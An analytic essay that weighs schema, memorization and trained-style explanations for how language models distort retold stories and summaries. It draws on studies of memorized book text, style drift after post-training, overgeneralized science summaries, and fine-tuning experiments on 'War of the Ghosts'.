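Suppose one of the English stories in the fine-tuning data has a widow leaving white chrysanthemums in a jam jar on a grave. If the model's retelling of the goat story also has white chrysanthemums in a jam jar, the memorization account explains it easily. The schema account can explain the flowers but not the jam jar, just as an office schema can't explain why someone remembers that the typewriter was an Underwood. If the retelling only mentions flowers, either account can explain it.

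An investigator could search the fine-tuning data for the words that the model added. But English stories describe people laying flowers on graves so often that some sentence will probably match. A match would show only that the model could have copied the words.

Both accounts also predict that models will distort unfamiliar stories more than familiar ones, though for different reasons. On the memorization account, a familiar story has a close match among the stored texts, so most of what the model copies from that match will agree with the story. An unfamiliar story has only loose matches, so the copied pieces are more likely to contradict it. Evidence of greater distortion in unfamiliar stories therefore doesn't favour the schema account over the memorization account.

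### Two definitions of memorization

Researchers usually split a training text into a prefix $p$, the opening words, and a suffix $s$, the words that follow. In extractable memorization, the model assigns the suffix a high probability given the prefix, $P(s \mid p)$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, so even a "high" value can be small when the suffix is long. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens and 0.0001 for suffixes of fifty.

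This definition is easy to apply, but it is too broad. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might complete with "John Doe". Even if that exact sentence is in the training data, the model may produce the name only because it is a common placeholder.

Counterfactual memorization deals with this by comparing models trained with a text to models trained without it. If $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ a training set that includes the text $x$, $S'$ one that leaves it out, and $L$ a measure of how well the resulting model does on $x$, then

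$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}[L(A(S'), x)]$$

Each average covers many training sets and training runs. Suppose models complete the sentence about the jam jar correctly 90% of the time if they trained on it and 5% of the time if they didn't. Its score is the difference, 0.85. For a sentence about laying flowers on a grave, the rates might be 90% and 85%, giving a score of only 0.05, because models can learn to complete it from the rest of their training data.

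The second definition is the right one for the dispute with the schema account because it measures what one particular text contributed. Applying it to every text means training another model without each one, which would take too much computation for pretraining. Fine-tuning takes far less, so an investigator who suspects the widow's story can remove it, fine-tune again and see whether the jam jar disappears, or use training methods that vary how much the model memorizes.

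### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Extractable text comes in several kinds, which Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to classify in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, and counted a sequence as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" divides memorized sequences into three categories. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses. Reconstruction covers sequences that follow a simple template, such as a repeating phrase or a list of rising numbers, which the model can produce exactly even if it never saw them. This sense of reconstruction is much narrower than Bartlett's. Recollection covers the remaining sequences, which seemed to be memory for text the model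 had seen only a few times.

Recitation made up most of the memorized text in models of every size, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. If the recollected sequences really were rare, larger models would be better at storing text after training on it only a few times, and they could memorize a lot of exact wording from a small fine-tuning set.

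*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) casts doubt on that. This later study examined the models' attention weights, which determine how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier one. If the categories involve different mechanisms, their weights should differ, and a separate neural network should be able to learn to identify the category from them. The network did not do this very well. For the category it handled worst, it scored 64.7% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

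Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of dividing up the text. The best had one category for text that wasn't memorized and two for text that was. Memorized text counts as a "guess" if the model can infer most of the suffix from the prefix, and as "recall" otherwise. This division raised the lowest score to 89%, and it still did better after a correction for the fact that fewer categories are easier to tell apart. Recollection did not show up as a separate mechanism. Dentan and colleagues suspect that many of the supposedly rare sequences had near-copies in the data or followed templates that the earlier rules missed.

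The "recall" that Dentan and colleagues describe depended on connections between neighbouring tokens in the model's last layers, so it isn't pure copying either. They connect this to work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that the prefix of a memorized passage triggers only some of the tokens that follow and that the model fills in the others with its ordinary ability to write. If that is right, even a word-for-word passage is partly the product of expectation and closely resembles the partial reconstruction that Brewer and Nakamura defended for people. However, the evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and it is indirect because Dentan and colleagues didn't switch off the connections to see whether recall failed.

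### What fine-tuned models have stored

Pythia models are text predictors that have not been post-trained to act as assistants. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all had that post-training. They fine-tuned the models on published books, then measured how much text the models reproduced from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

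Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output matched about 7% of the words in an average book, and no match ran longer than 26 words. Afterwards, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Knowing what such books are like is not enough to reproduce passages of that length, so these results refute any version of the schema account in which models keep only general knowledge, the counterpart of pure reconstruction in people.

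The percentages are harder to interpret than the long passages. Liu and colleagues count a word as reproduced if it falls within a match of at least five words in any of many attempts. On this measure, text that the fine-tuned models wrote for one book covered 11% of an unrelated book. The averages after fine-tuning were well above that, at 35% for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 49% for books by other authors, which probably scored higher because they include many bestsellers. But in that second group, 77% of the reproduced words were in matches of five to nine words, and under 6% were in matches of more than fifty. Multiplying the averages suggests that passages of more than fifty words covered about 3% of a typical book in that group.

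Results vary widely between books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages longer than fifty words. DeepSeek's score for Sally Rooney's *Normal People* was 39%, yet none of its outputs matched the novel for more than 18 words in a row. Matches this short could be stored fragments or phrases that many writers would use for the same scene. The comparison with unrelated books doesn't rule out the second possibility, because those books have different scenes.

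The transfer between authors is the most important result for the hypothesis about training communities. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, and the models reproduced long passages by unrelated writers. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave similar results. So the passages were already in the weights, and fine-tuning made the models produce them.

Meta released both the pretrained and post-trained versions of its open model Llama-3.1-405B, which makes this easier to see. The pretrained version reproduced up to 92% of a book. Post-training cut the scores to 10–25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought them back to 50–80%. Scores for two French novels also recovered, although the fine-tuning text was in English.

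Liu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning text. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect and produced almost no long passages. They conclude that fine-tuning restores the model's access to stored text when the fine-tuning text overlaps with its pretraining data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do. That is plausible, but they ran this comparison on one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Machine-written stories also differ from literary novels in style, which may explain part of the difference.

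It is hard to explain a community's influence on a model's outputs by memorization. Models fine-tuned on Murakami reproduced text by Gaiman and Atwood. The three models, each from a different company, also tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, and they reproduced more of the books that had more ratings on Goodreads. If fine-tuning mainly releases text from pretraining, then intrusions should tend to come from famous books, whichever community supplied the fine-tuning data. Two models fine-tuned on different communities would then change a story in the same way. On this account, the changes could depend on the community only if the models stored text during fine-tuning.

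The models also often reproduced a passage from a different part of the book than the one they were supposed to be writing. This was true of 40% of the matches longer than twenty words for GPT-4o, 21% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. One passage from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. The misplaced passages tended to resemble the intended ones in meaning, and were 4.4 times as likely as chance to come from the tenth of the book most similar to the intended passage. This is close to what the memorization account requires, because it shows that a loosely related input can be enough to make a model reproduce stored text.

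Stored and invented material can also appear in the same output. GPT-4o wrote a version of a dinner party in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's novel *Americanah*. In the novel, a Haitian poet says that she dated a white man for three years and that race was never an issue. In the model's version, she has a white husband and talks about bringing her children to America. About 200 words of the heroine's reply are the same as in the book. An investigator would probably attribute the husband to a schema and the speech to memorization, so examining only one of them would give an incomplete explanation of the output.

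These findings show what text is stored in the weights and how readily a model reproduces it when writing a book's scenes without the book in its prompt. They don't show how often stored text gets into a retelling when the source is in the prompt, although news summarizers do sometimes add memorized phrases.

### Telling stored passages from common phrases

A way to judge the short matches would be to check whether a phrase is tied to its original context or is likely in many contexts. Tiwari and colleagues turned this idea into a test that needs no retraining. They divide the probability of the suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after other prefixes, $q_1$ to $q_c$, drawn at random from the training data:

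$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}, \qquad P(s) \approx \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)$$

If a model produces two suffixes with a probability of 0.6 after their own prefixes, both would count as extractable. Suppose the first has an average probability of 0.3 after other prefixes. Its ratio is then 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the model would often have written it without its own prefix. If the second has an average probability of 0.0001, its ratio is 0.6/0.0001 = 6,000. The model hardly ever writes it except after its own prefix, as one would expect if it had stored the two together. A sequence counts as memorized if both $P(s \mid p)$ and the ratio exceed set thresholds.

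Tiwari and colleagues first checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization. They took 50 prefix-suffix pairs from Wikipedia, trained small models with and without each pair, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures. The sample is small, but the correlation is high enough to use the ratio for ranking sequences, which is the only use they recommend.

They then applied the test to two families of pretrained models, OPT and LLaMA. In the largest models, 55 to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorized failed the test. Short names, many of them of famous people and places, had the highest failure rates. About 40% failed even in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, which is possible because a unique sequence can still be made of very ordinary parts. The share that passed also tended to fall as models got bigger. So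 the growth in extractable text with model size, which Prashanth and colleagues partly attribute to recollection, may be due more to better guessing.

The 55 to 90% figure depends on the threshold for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model, using the average ratio for sequences known to be easy to predict, which doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. They tested only pretrained models. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to texts, so random prefixes from the pretraining data may give the wrong average for an assistant. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of a fine-tuned model's apparent memorization is really something else.

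It also does not undo the findings on books, because a passage of 460 words is not a common phrase and its average probability after random prefixes must be close to zero. The test is relevant to the matches of five to nine words, which make up most of what Liu and colleagues counted.

The test has a further problem in the dispute with the schema account, because it averages a phrase's probability over prefixes of every kind. Suppose a model gives "laid flowers on his grave" a probability of 0.6 after a certain sentence about a visit to a cemetery. After random prefixes, including recipes and software manuals, the average might be 0.0001. The ratio is then 6,000, and the test counts the phrase as memorized. But after other sentences about visits to cemeteries, the average might be 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2. A schema concerns one kind of situation, so only the second comparison could separate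 it from memorization. An investigator studying retellings should therefore draw the other prefixes from scenes of the same kind.

The test can also err in the other direction. If fine-tuning makes a stored passage surface for many kinds of prompts, as the passage from *Midnight's Children* did within its own book, its average probability goes up and its ratio goes down. A passage could in principle surface so often that it looked like a common phrase.

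### How stored examples can behave like a schema

The best theoretical argument for the memorization account is that stored texts can lead to the same behaviour as general expectations, although the argument so far has assumed otherwise. It comes from a multiple-trace model of human memory that the psychologist Douglas Hintzman published in 1986. In this model, every experience leaves its own trace, and memory contains nothing else. A cue activates all the traces at once, and those most similar to it become the most active. The person remembers the sum of all the traces, weighted by how active each one is.

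Hintzman calculated a trace's activation by cubing its similarity. Suppose memory holds one story with a similarity of 0.9 to the goat story, in which a family kills an animal for a dead relative, and several with a similarity of 0.6, in which families bring flowers. Let an animal count as −1 and flowers as +1. The close match contributes −0.9³, or −0.729, and each flower story contributes 0.6³, or 0.216. The close match therefore outweighs three flower stories, which total 0.648, but not four, which total 0.864.

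With four flower stories in memory, the model returns flowers, even though the story most like the cue has an animal in it. The model never forms a schema for honouring the dead. The general expectation exists only while the traces are being added together, but someone who saw only the output would say that the model had such a schema and had changed the story to fit it.

This result depends on cubing the similarity. If activation were equal to similarity, two flower stories would outweigh the close match, since 1.2 is more than 0.9. If it were similarity to the tenth power, it would take 58 flower stories. A high power makes memory return the nearest text almost unchanged, and a low one makes it return something like an average. The same store of traces can therefore behave like a memorizer or like a schema, depending on how strongly it favours close matches.

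Hintzman used the model to explain results that psychologists had taken as evidence that people abstract a general pattern and store it separately. Posner and Keele had shown people distorted versions of a pattern of dots, but never the pattern itself. People later classified the original pattern well, and a week's delay reduced their accuracy less on the original than on the versions they had studied. In Hintzman's model, the original does well because it resembles all of the traces. It also holds up better over time because traces lose details at random, and the losses partly cancel out when many traces contribute. A studied version relies heavily on its own trace, so it benefits less from this. A store of separate traces would therefore also produce the growing influence of expectation after a delay, which seemed to favour the schema account.

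The model is wrong about neural networks in one respect, since training doesn't store a separate trace for each text. But Hintzman's argument that schema-like behaviour is not evidence against stored examples holds even if no real memory works that way.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The schema and memorization accounts are compatible if the schema account claims only that outputs move toward what is typical of the training community, and the memorization account claims only that this tendency comes from stored examples acting together. The memorization account would then offer a mechanism for the behaviour the schema account describes. Both predict the same outputs, so no collection of retellings could distinguish them, and for most practical purposes the difference wouldn't matter.

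There is also a dispute about whether the network has a general representation of funerals, separate from anything it stored about particular ones. The dispute concerns the inside of the network, so investigators would need something like Dentan and colleagues' work on attention weights to make progress on it.

Outputs can settle the conflict between a schema account on which an intrusion depends on many texts and a memorization account on which it depends on one or a few. If the intrusion is memorized, it should carry details peculiar to its source, such as the jam jar, and often the source's wording. If it comes from a schema, it should be typical of the community and appear in wording that no training text contains. Peculiar details are strong evidence of memorization, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, because a model can take an event from a single story and paraphrase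 it.

Removing texts gives a cleaner answer, as Hintzman's numbers show. With four flower stories, removing one lowers the total for flowers from 0.864 to 0.648, and the goat comes back. With forty, removing one leaves 8.424, and the output stays the same. An investigator who finds flowers in a retelling can remove the most similar fine-tuning story, retrain, and repeat with the next most similar. If the flowers vanish after one or two removals, they came from particular texts. If they persist until hardly any stories about graves are left, the schema account is the better description. If they persist after all of those stories are gone, they probably predate fine-tuning or come from a writing habit unrelated to graves.

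## The trained-style account: outputs as the manner that post-training rewards

On the trained-style account, flowers replace the goat because post-training rewards a mild manner, and the model would soften a violent story from Leeds in the same way. Post-training also rewards habits of length, neutrality, polish and confidence.

Such habits could grow from very slight preferences. Suppose raters who compare two retellings choose the milder one 60% of the time, whatever the story. Reward models usually treat the gap between two scores as the log-odds that a rater will prefer one answer, so mildness earns ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Preference optimization trades reward against distance from the reference model, and the best possible trade is

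$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, mildness multiplies an answer's odds by about 57. A model that wrote mild and blunt retellings equally often before training would write mild ones 98% of the time after it. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the example shows that a weak preference can produce a nearly uniform manner. The multiplier is the same for every story because the raters' preference didn't depend on the story.

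### What models do to other people's essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model. Another model classified each essay's stance. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

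The trial randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Those who had the model write their essays may have been people without a firm opinion about money, so the trial doesn't establish that the model made anyone's essay neutral.

The second experiment avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, complete the essay or expand it. The students' revisions show how the original writers used the same feedback.

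To compare the revisions, the researchers used a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and projected the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. All three models moved the essays further and in a common direction, into a region that contained no human draft or revision.

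The students changed the frequency of most parts of speech by less than 5%. Under the general instruction, the models used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns. They also used more positive and more negative words, so "neutral" describes their manner poorly. Many of their revisions favoured self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". When instructed to fix the grammar, Claude dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

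The general claim about grammar edits is weaker than this example suggests. The expert feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model given that feedback while fixing grammar had conflicting instructions. On one embedding scale, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini without the feedback, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with it. The "minimal" instruction was actually a prompt to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On a second scale, without feedback, that prompt moved the essays by 0.347 and 0.240, while the grammar prompt moved them by 0.039 and 0.051. The common direction therefore mainly shows what models do when asked for a rewrite.

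Abdulhai and colleagues also compared 18,000 peer reviews for a machine-learning conference. Reviews that a detector classified as model-written contained less about clarity and more about reproducibility than human reviews of the same papers. This difference concerns what reviewers look for, so it adds little evidence about rewriting.

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) found a similar common direction when GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. All 13 of his measures of style moved the same way in all three models, with fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and more commas. The results changed little whether the prompt asked the model to "improve" the story or just to "rewrite" it.

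Contractions fell sharply in transcribed speech, but van Nuenen reports that they rose slightly in recollections that were already formal (although the effect size he prints for the recollections indicates a slight fall). If they did rise, the models were moving texts toward a target from both sides, as the compromise formula describes. The trained-style account can therefore use the same arithmetic as the schema account. The two accounts differ on where the target $m$ comes from, and so on whether it would move if the training community changed.

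*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened the traces of each author's native language.

The loss was larger than the difference between abstracts written before and after language models came into use. Inputs from different communities came out more alike, as the trained-style account predicts. But the shared manner may not be culturally neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which AI suggestions shifted people's writing toward Western styles. A Western-looking change in a retelling could therefore come from a manner the model applies to everything.

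### Which community writes like that?

The revised essays landed in an empty region of the map, which a simple schema account has trouble explaining. If a model moves texts toward what its training community usually writes, the results should end up among that community's texts. Older base models, which have had no post-training, did roughly that. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Zamaraeva et al., 2026) recounts an earlier study in which human news writers differed more from one another than from any of the models, as if each model were an average writer. But if nobody writes like the revised essays, the models could not have learned that style from any community's expectations.

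However, the region is empty only in the sense that it contains no essays from a sample of 86 students. Newspaper columnists might write that way, but Abdulhai and colleagues didn't map any columns.

A defender of the schema account can also say that the relevant community is the annotators plus a large amount of machine-written training text. Annotators can prefer prose that none of them would write. Machine-written text also has its own conventions. *SCAR* (2024), a study of fine-tuning data selection, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers kept to a consistent structure while human answers varied more. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compared models' English with human English, a base model did best overall. Another base model, davinci-002, also did very well. It was the last model in the comparison whose training data contained no text from earlier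 language models.

This reply is reasonable, but it seriously weakens the schema account. Some person or model always supplied the training signal, so the account could now fit a change in any direction. The reply also replaces what people expect with what they approve of, since an annotator who rewards a gentle ending may not expect families to behave gently.

A manner might even arise without any community behind it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. They proved that this training sets no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. But separate runs from the same model and data drifted differently, so this process doesn't explain why three companies' models moved essays in the same direction. Similar annotators or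 shared machine-written data would explain it better.

### More predictable stories

Comparing finished models can't show when a manner appeared. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, which gave 1,389 usable stories.

The researchers measured the average token surprise of each story. Token surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a second model gives a token as it reads the story. For each family's stories, the second model was the other family's base model, so no model scored its own writing.

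| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, average surprise | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| After direct preference optimization | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 7.7% lower | no such stage |

After Zephyr's supervised fine-tuning, the reader's typical probability for the next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 12% to 21%. Almost all of the total change happened at that stage, which suggests that it came more from the demonstrations than from raters' comparisons.

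Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how much more familiar each story was to its family's finished model than to its base model. This difference kept growing through preference optimization. Some of it came from a general chatbot style, because the same stories also tended to be familiar to the other family's finished model. After they subtracted this shared part, about two thirds of the change remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr, so each family also had its own style. The same training barely moved the models toward preferring predictable stories when they acted as judges.

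Greater predictability alone doesn't show that a schema is at work. These stories weren't retellings of a source, so expectation had nothing to distort. Stories can become less surprising because their plots become more conventional, but also because the model uses stock phrases, recites memorized sentences or makes fewer mistakes. One base-model story, for example, repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence. When the researchers tried to make the finished Zephyr model less predictable, some of its stories stopped making sense, and the researchers could not separate predictability from quality.

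The reader's expectations also come from general pretraining, not from any particular community. In a more useful test, two readers, each fine-tuned on a different community's stories, would score how surprising they find the same retellings. The schema account predicts that a model's retellings will become less surprising mainly to the reader that shares its training community. The trained-style account predicts that surprise will fall by a similar amount for both readers.

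### Summaries that claim too much

Summaries of research are a better test in one respect, because the source is in the prompt. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. It counted a conclusion as generalized if it described whole categories of people or things without a quantifier, put a result in the present tense or recommended an action. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a group of young patients. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

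Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalized conclusion. The summaries often contained more generalized conclusions, even when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized, simple prompt | Generalized, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ reliably from the articles in this respect.

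*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models make a related change, altering how certain a claim sounds. It does not exactly replicate the earlier study, since a claim can become broader without sounding more certain. The models were asked to rewrite single scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Claude models had been the most faithful in the earlier study, but here Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

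The direction was less uniform. Gemini made 50% of the findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 did so for only 15% and more often made them sound less certain. The two studies' results on sampling randomness also conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalizations at the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion there.

These changes could come from a scientific schema, a journalistic one or a rewarded manner. The scientific schema is the least convincing explanation. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may inherit overgeneralization from the texts they learn from, since scientists also overgeneralize. But a model that shared medical writers' expectations should generalize about as often as they do, and Llama's rate was 89%, compared with 20% for the abstracts. *Generics in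 science communication* (2026) proposes that models interpret unquantified statements more broadly than their authors intend. That may contribute, but the most common change in Peters and Chin-Yee's data turned a quantified claim into an unquantified one, so the source often had no unquantified statement to misread.

A journalistic schema explains the news rewrites better. Some models switched to phrases such as "Researchers have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". But journalists' own versions of the findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, while the five models in the main experiment changed it in 38–64% of cases even when asked only for a plain paraphrase. The comparison with journalists is rough because they wrote for their own purposes and didn't follow the same instructions.

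The best remaining explanation for why models overgeneralize more than human writers is that post-training rewards a manner of writing that does so. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for words expressing certainty emerged after training on human feedback. But neither study compared the same model's summaries before and after such training. Claude's results in the earlier study also show that post-training need not produce overgeneralization, so the explanation must depend on what a particular developer rewards.

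These explanations may become harder to tell apart. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after the spread of language models, found that hedging words in abstracts fell by 22.8%. If scientists are adopting the models' manner, later models will learn it in pretraining as a convention of scientific writing.

### How the account could fail

The trained-style account predicts that copies of one model, fine-tuned on different communities' stories but otherwise post-trained identically, will soften the goat story in the same way. None of these studies has tested this, because they varied the inputs and the models but not the community. If the fine-tuning on stories comes last, it could overwrite the manner that post-training rewarded, much as fine-tuning on novels undid earlier post-training and led models to output stored text. An investigator should therefore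 check that the manner survives.

The account also predicts that instructions will affect the outputs. Asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the effects van Nuenen measured by 32%, although most measures still moved in the same direction. Belem and colleagues cut distortion in news rewrites from 64% to 42% by adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty. The accuracy prompt that backfired is harder to explain. Asking for accuracy may lead a model to write more authoritatively, but nobody has tested that.

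Strict instructions also reduced errors in people, so a smaller change under strict instructions doesn't favour this account over the schema account. Asking for a different manner, such as a blunt retelling that doesn't soften violence, would be more informative. If the goat reappears, the trained manner probably caused its omission. If the family still lays flowers in the blunt version, the flowers more likely come from an expectation about graves.

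Finally, the shift should appear at the stage where developers train the style. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that Llama base models used several grammatical features about as often as people do, while instruction-tuned models wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style. Changing the reward should also change the manner. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) rewarded a model for edits that preserved meaning and followed human editing patterns, and its edits became more like people's.

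Base models don't reliably follow requests, so the stage test needs a prompt that elicits a retelling without asking for one. An investigator could show the base model several stories, each followed by a faithful retelling, then add the goat story and let the model continue with a retelling of it. The post-trained versions would get the same prompt. If the base model already replaces the goat with flowers as often as the post-trained versions do, post-training did not introduce the change.

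## Whether added details come from the fine-tuning data

Under the trained-style account, copies of one post-trained model should change a story in much the same way even after further fine-tuning on different texts. If each copy instead adds details that fit its own texts, a rewarded style can't fully explain the changes, but this result wouldn't show whether the details come from schemas or stored text.

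### Five versions of "War of the Ghosts"

Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, ran a comparison of this kind with the story Bartlett used. In their theory of human memory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which gradually learns general knowledge from them. They simulate the neocortex with a language model and the replay with fine-tuning. They state that they are not arguing that language models mirror the brain, and the experiment is most useful here as a result about a language model.

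Spens and Burgess used Mistral 7B, a small open model that already followed instructions. They fine-tuned separate copies, each on 1,000 Wikipedia articles from a single category: politics, health, the universe, sport or nature. They used the first 5,000 characters of every article and went through the set ten times. They then fine-tuned each copy on the original text of "War of the Ghosts" and prompted it with only the opening words, "One night, two young men from Egulac", so it had to produce the rest of the story from its weights.

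| Articles | Something the model added to the story |
|---|---|
| Nature | Fifteen men go out in a canoe to hunt caribou, and a storm breaks the canoe to pieces |
| Health | A doctor bandages the man's wound and gives him medicine for the pain |
| Sport | The men go to a field and play football, and "this time" the Egulac men win |
| Politics | The men win acquittal on a charge |
| Universe | A god brings forth the sun, the moon and the stars |

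These are selected examples, and others fit their category less well. The health model also wrote that a court convicted some perpetrators of murder, and the sport model wrote that a hunter crept out into the darkness with a bow and arrow.

The systematic evidence comes from two measures. The first counted words in the continuations that were not in the original story. Word clouds made from 10,000 continuations per category showed that these new words were typical of the fine-tuning articles. The second used embeddings of 100 continuations per category. The recalled stories were closer than the original story to the model's own articles, and on a two-dimensional map, each model's versions moved toward its own articles. The map is more informative than the distances alone because a general drift toward encyclopaedia prose would have moved all five sets the same way.

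Spens and Burgess also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Higher temperatures produced more new words. But the model distorted the story even when it always chose the most probable word, so random sampling was not the only cause.

The amount of training matters too, as tests on a separate set of 500 very short stories showed. In one story, Jane oversleeps and arrives late on her first day at a new job. Asked why she was late, the model guessed traffic before training on the story and answered correctly afterwards. More training on the stories brought the model's versions closer to the originals. Training on new stories then moved them away again, until the model's version had Jane saving up to buy a house. In terms of the compromise formula, repeated training on a story reduces the noise in the model's record of it, and later training on something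 else increases the noise. The number of intrusions therefore depends on when the experimenter stops training, and only the differences between the five models are much evidence of where the intrusions came from.

Those differences are hard to explain by trained style alone, because all five copies had the same instruction training. However, they were trained on the articles afterward, and ten passes through them may have overwritten some of the model's usual style. The experiment shows that fine-tuning data can supply added details, but not that it usually does so in a finished assistant.

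The results don't show whether the added details come from schemas or from stored text. In their main text, Spens and Burgess report no search for phrases copied from the articles. The line about the god who brings forth the sun, the moon and the stars could easily come from an article on creation myths, and searching the 1,000 articles would show whether it did. The football match is more likely to come from a schema, because a raid and a match both have two sides and a winner, and a Wikipedia article is unlikely to have reported a victory for the men of Egulac. Even so, the published extract doesn't show whether the match replaced the raid or was added to it.

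A bigger problem for the hypothesis about training communities is that the five sets differ in subject, not in who wrote them. The experiment shows that a model adds subjects it has recently trained on, but someone who follows sport doesn't expect a war party to stop for a game of football. The hypothesis predicts that two communities' texts about the same subject, such as funerals, would change a story in different ways.

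"War of the Ghosts" is also a poor choice for testing how a language model handles an unfamiliar story. Psychologists have reprinted and discussed it for decades, so Mistral's pretraining data probably included it. Its inclusion would not explain the differences between the five copies, which all started from the same weights.

### Stories that stop too early or too late

Another of their simulations concerns where a story ends. Earlier experimenters had shown people videos that stopped before a natural ending or continued past one. People often remembered the unfinished videos as going further than they did, and often left out the end of the overlong ones.

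Spens and Burgess imitated this with 100 unfinished stories, 100 overextended ones and 100 ordinary ones. They kept the unfinished and overextended stories the same length, so length could not explain the result. They compressed each story into a vector, a list of numbers that captured its gist, and had Mistral rebuild the story from that vector and the first 100 characters.

One unfinished story breaks off while Jake is playing guitar at an audition. In the rebuilt version, the band accepts him and he becomes an awesome player. In an overextended story, Emily's dog runs away and the text later shifts to a fragment about peer pressure. The rebuilt version leaves out the fragment and ends when Emily finds the dog. Across the whole set, the model more often extended unfinished stories and more often shortened overextended ones. The same pattern appeared after fine-tuning on the rebuilt versions.

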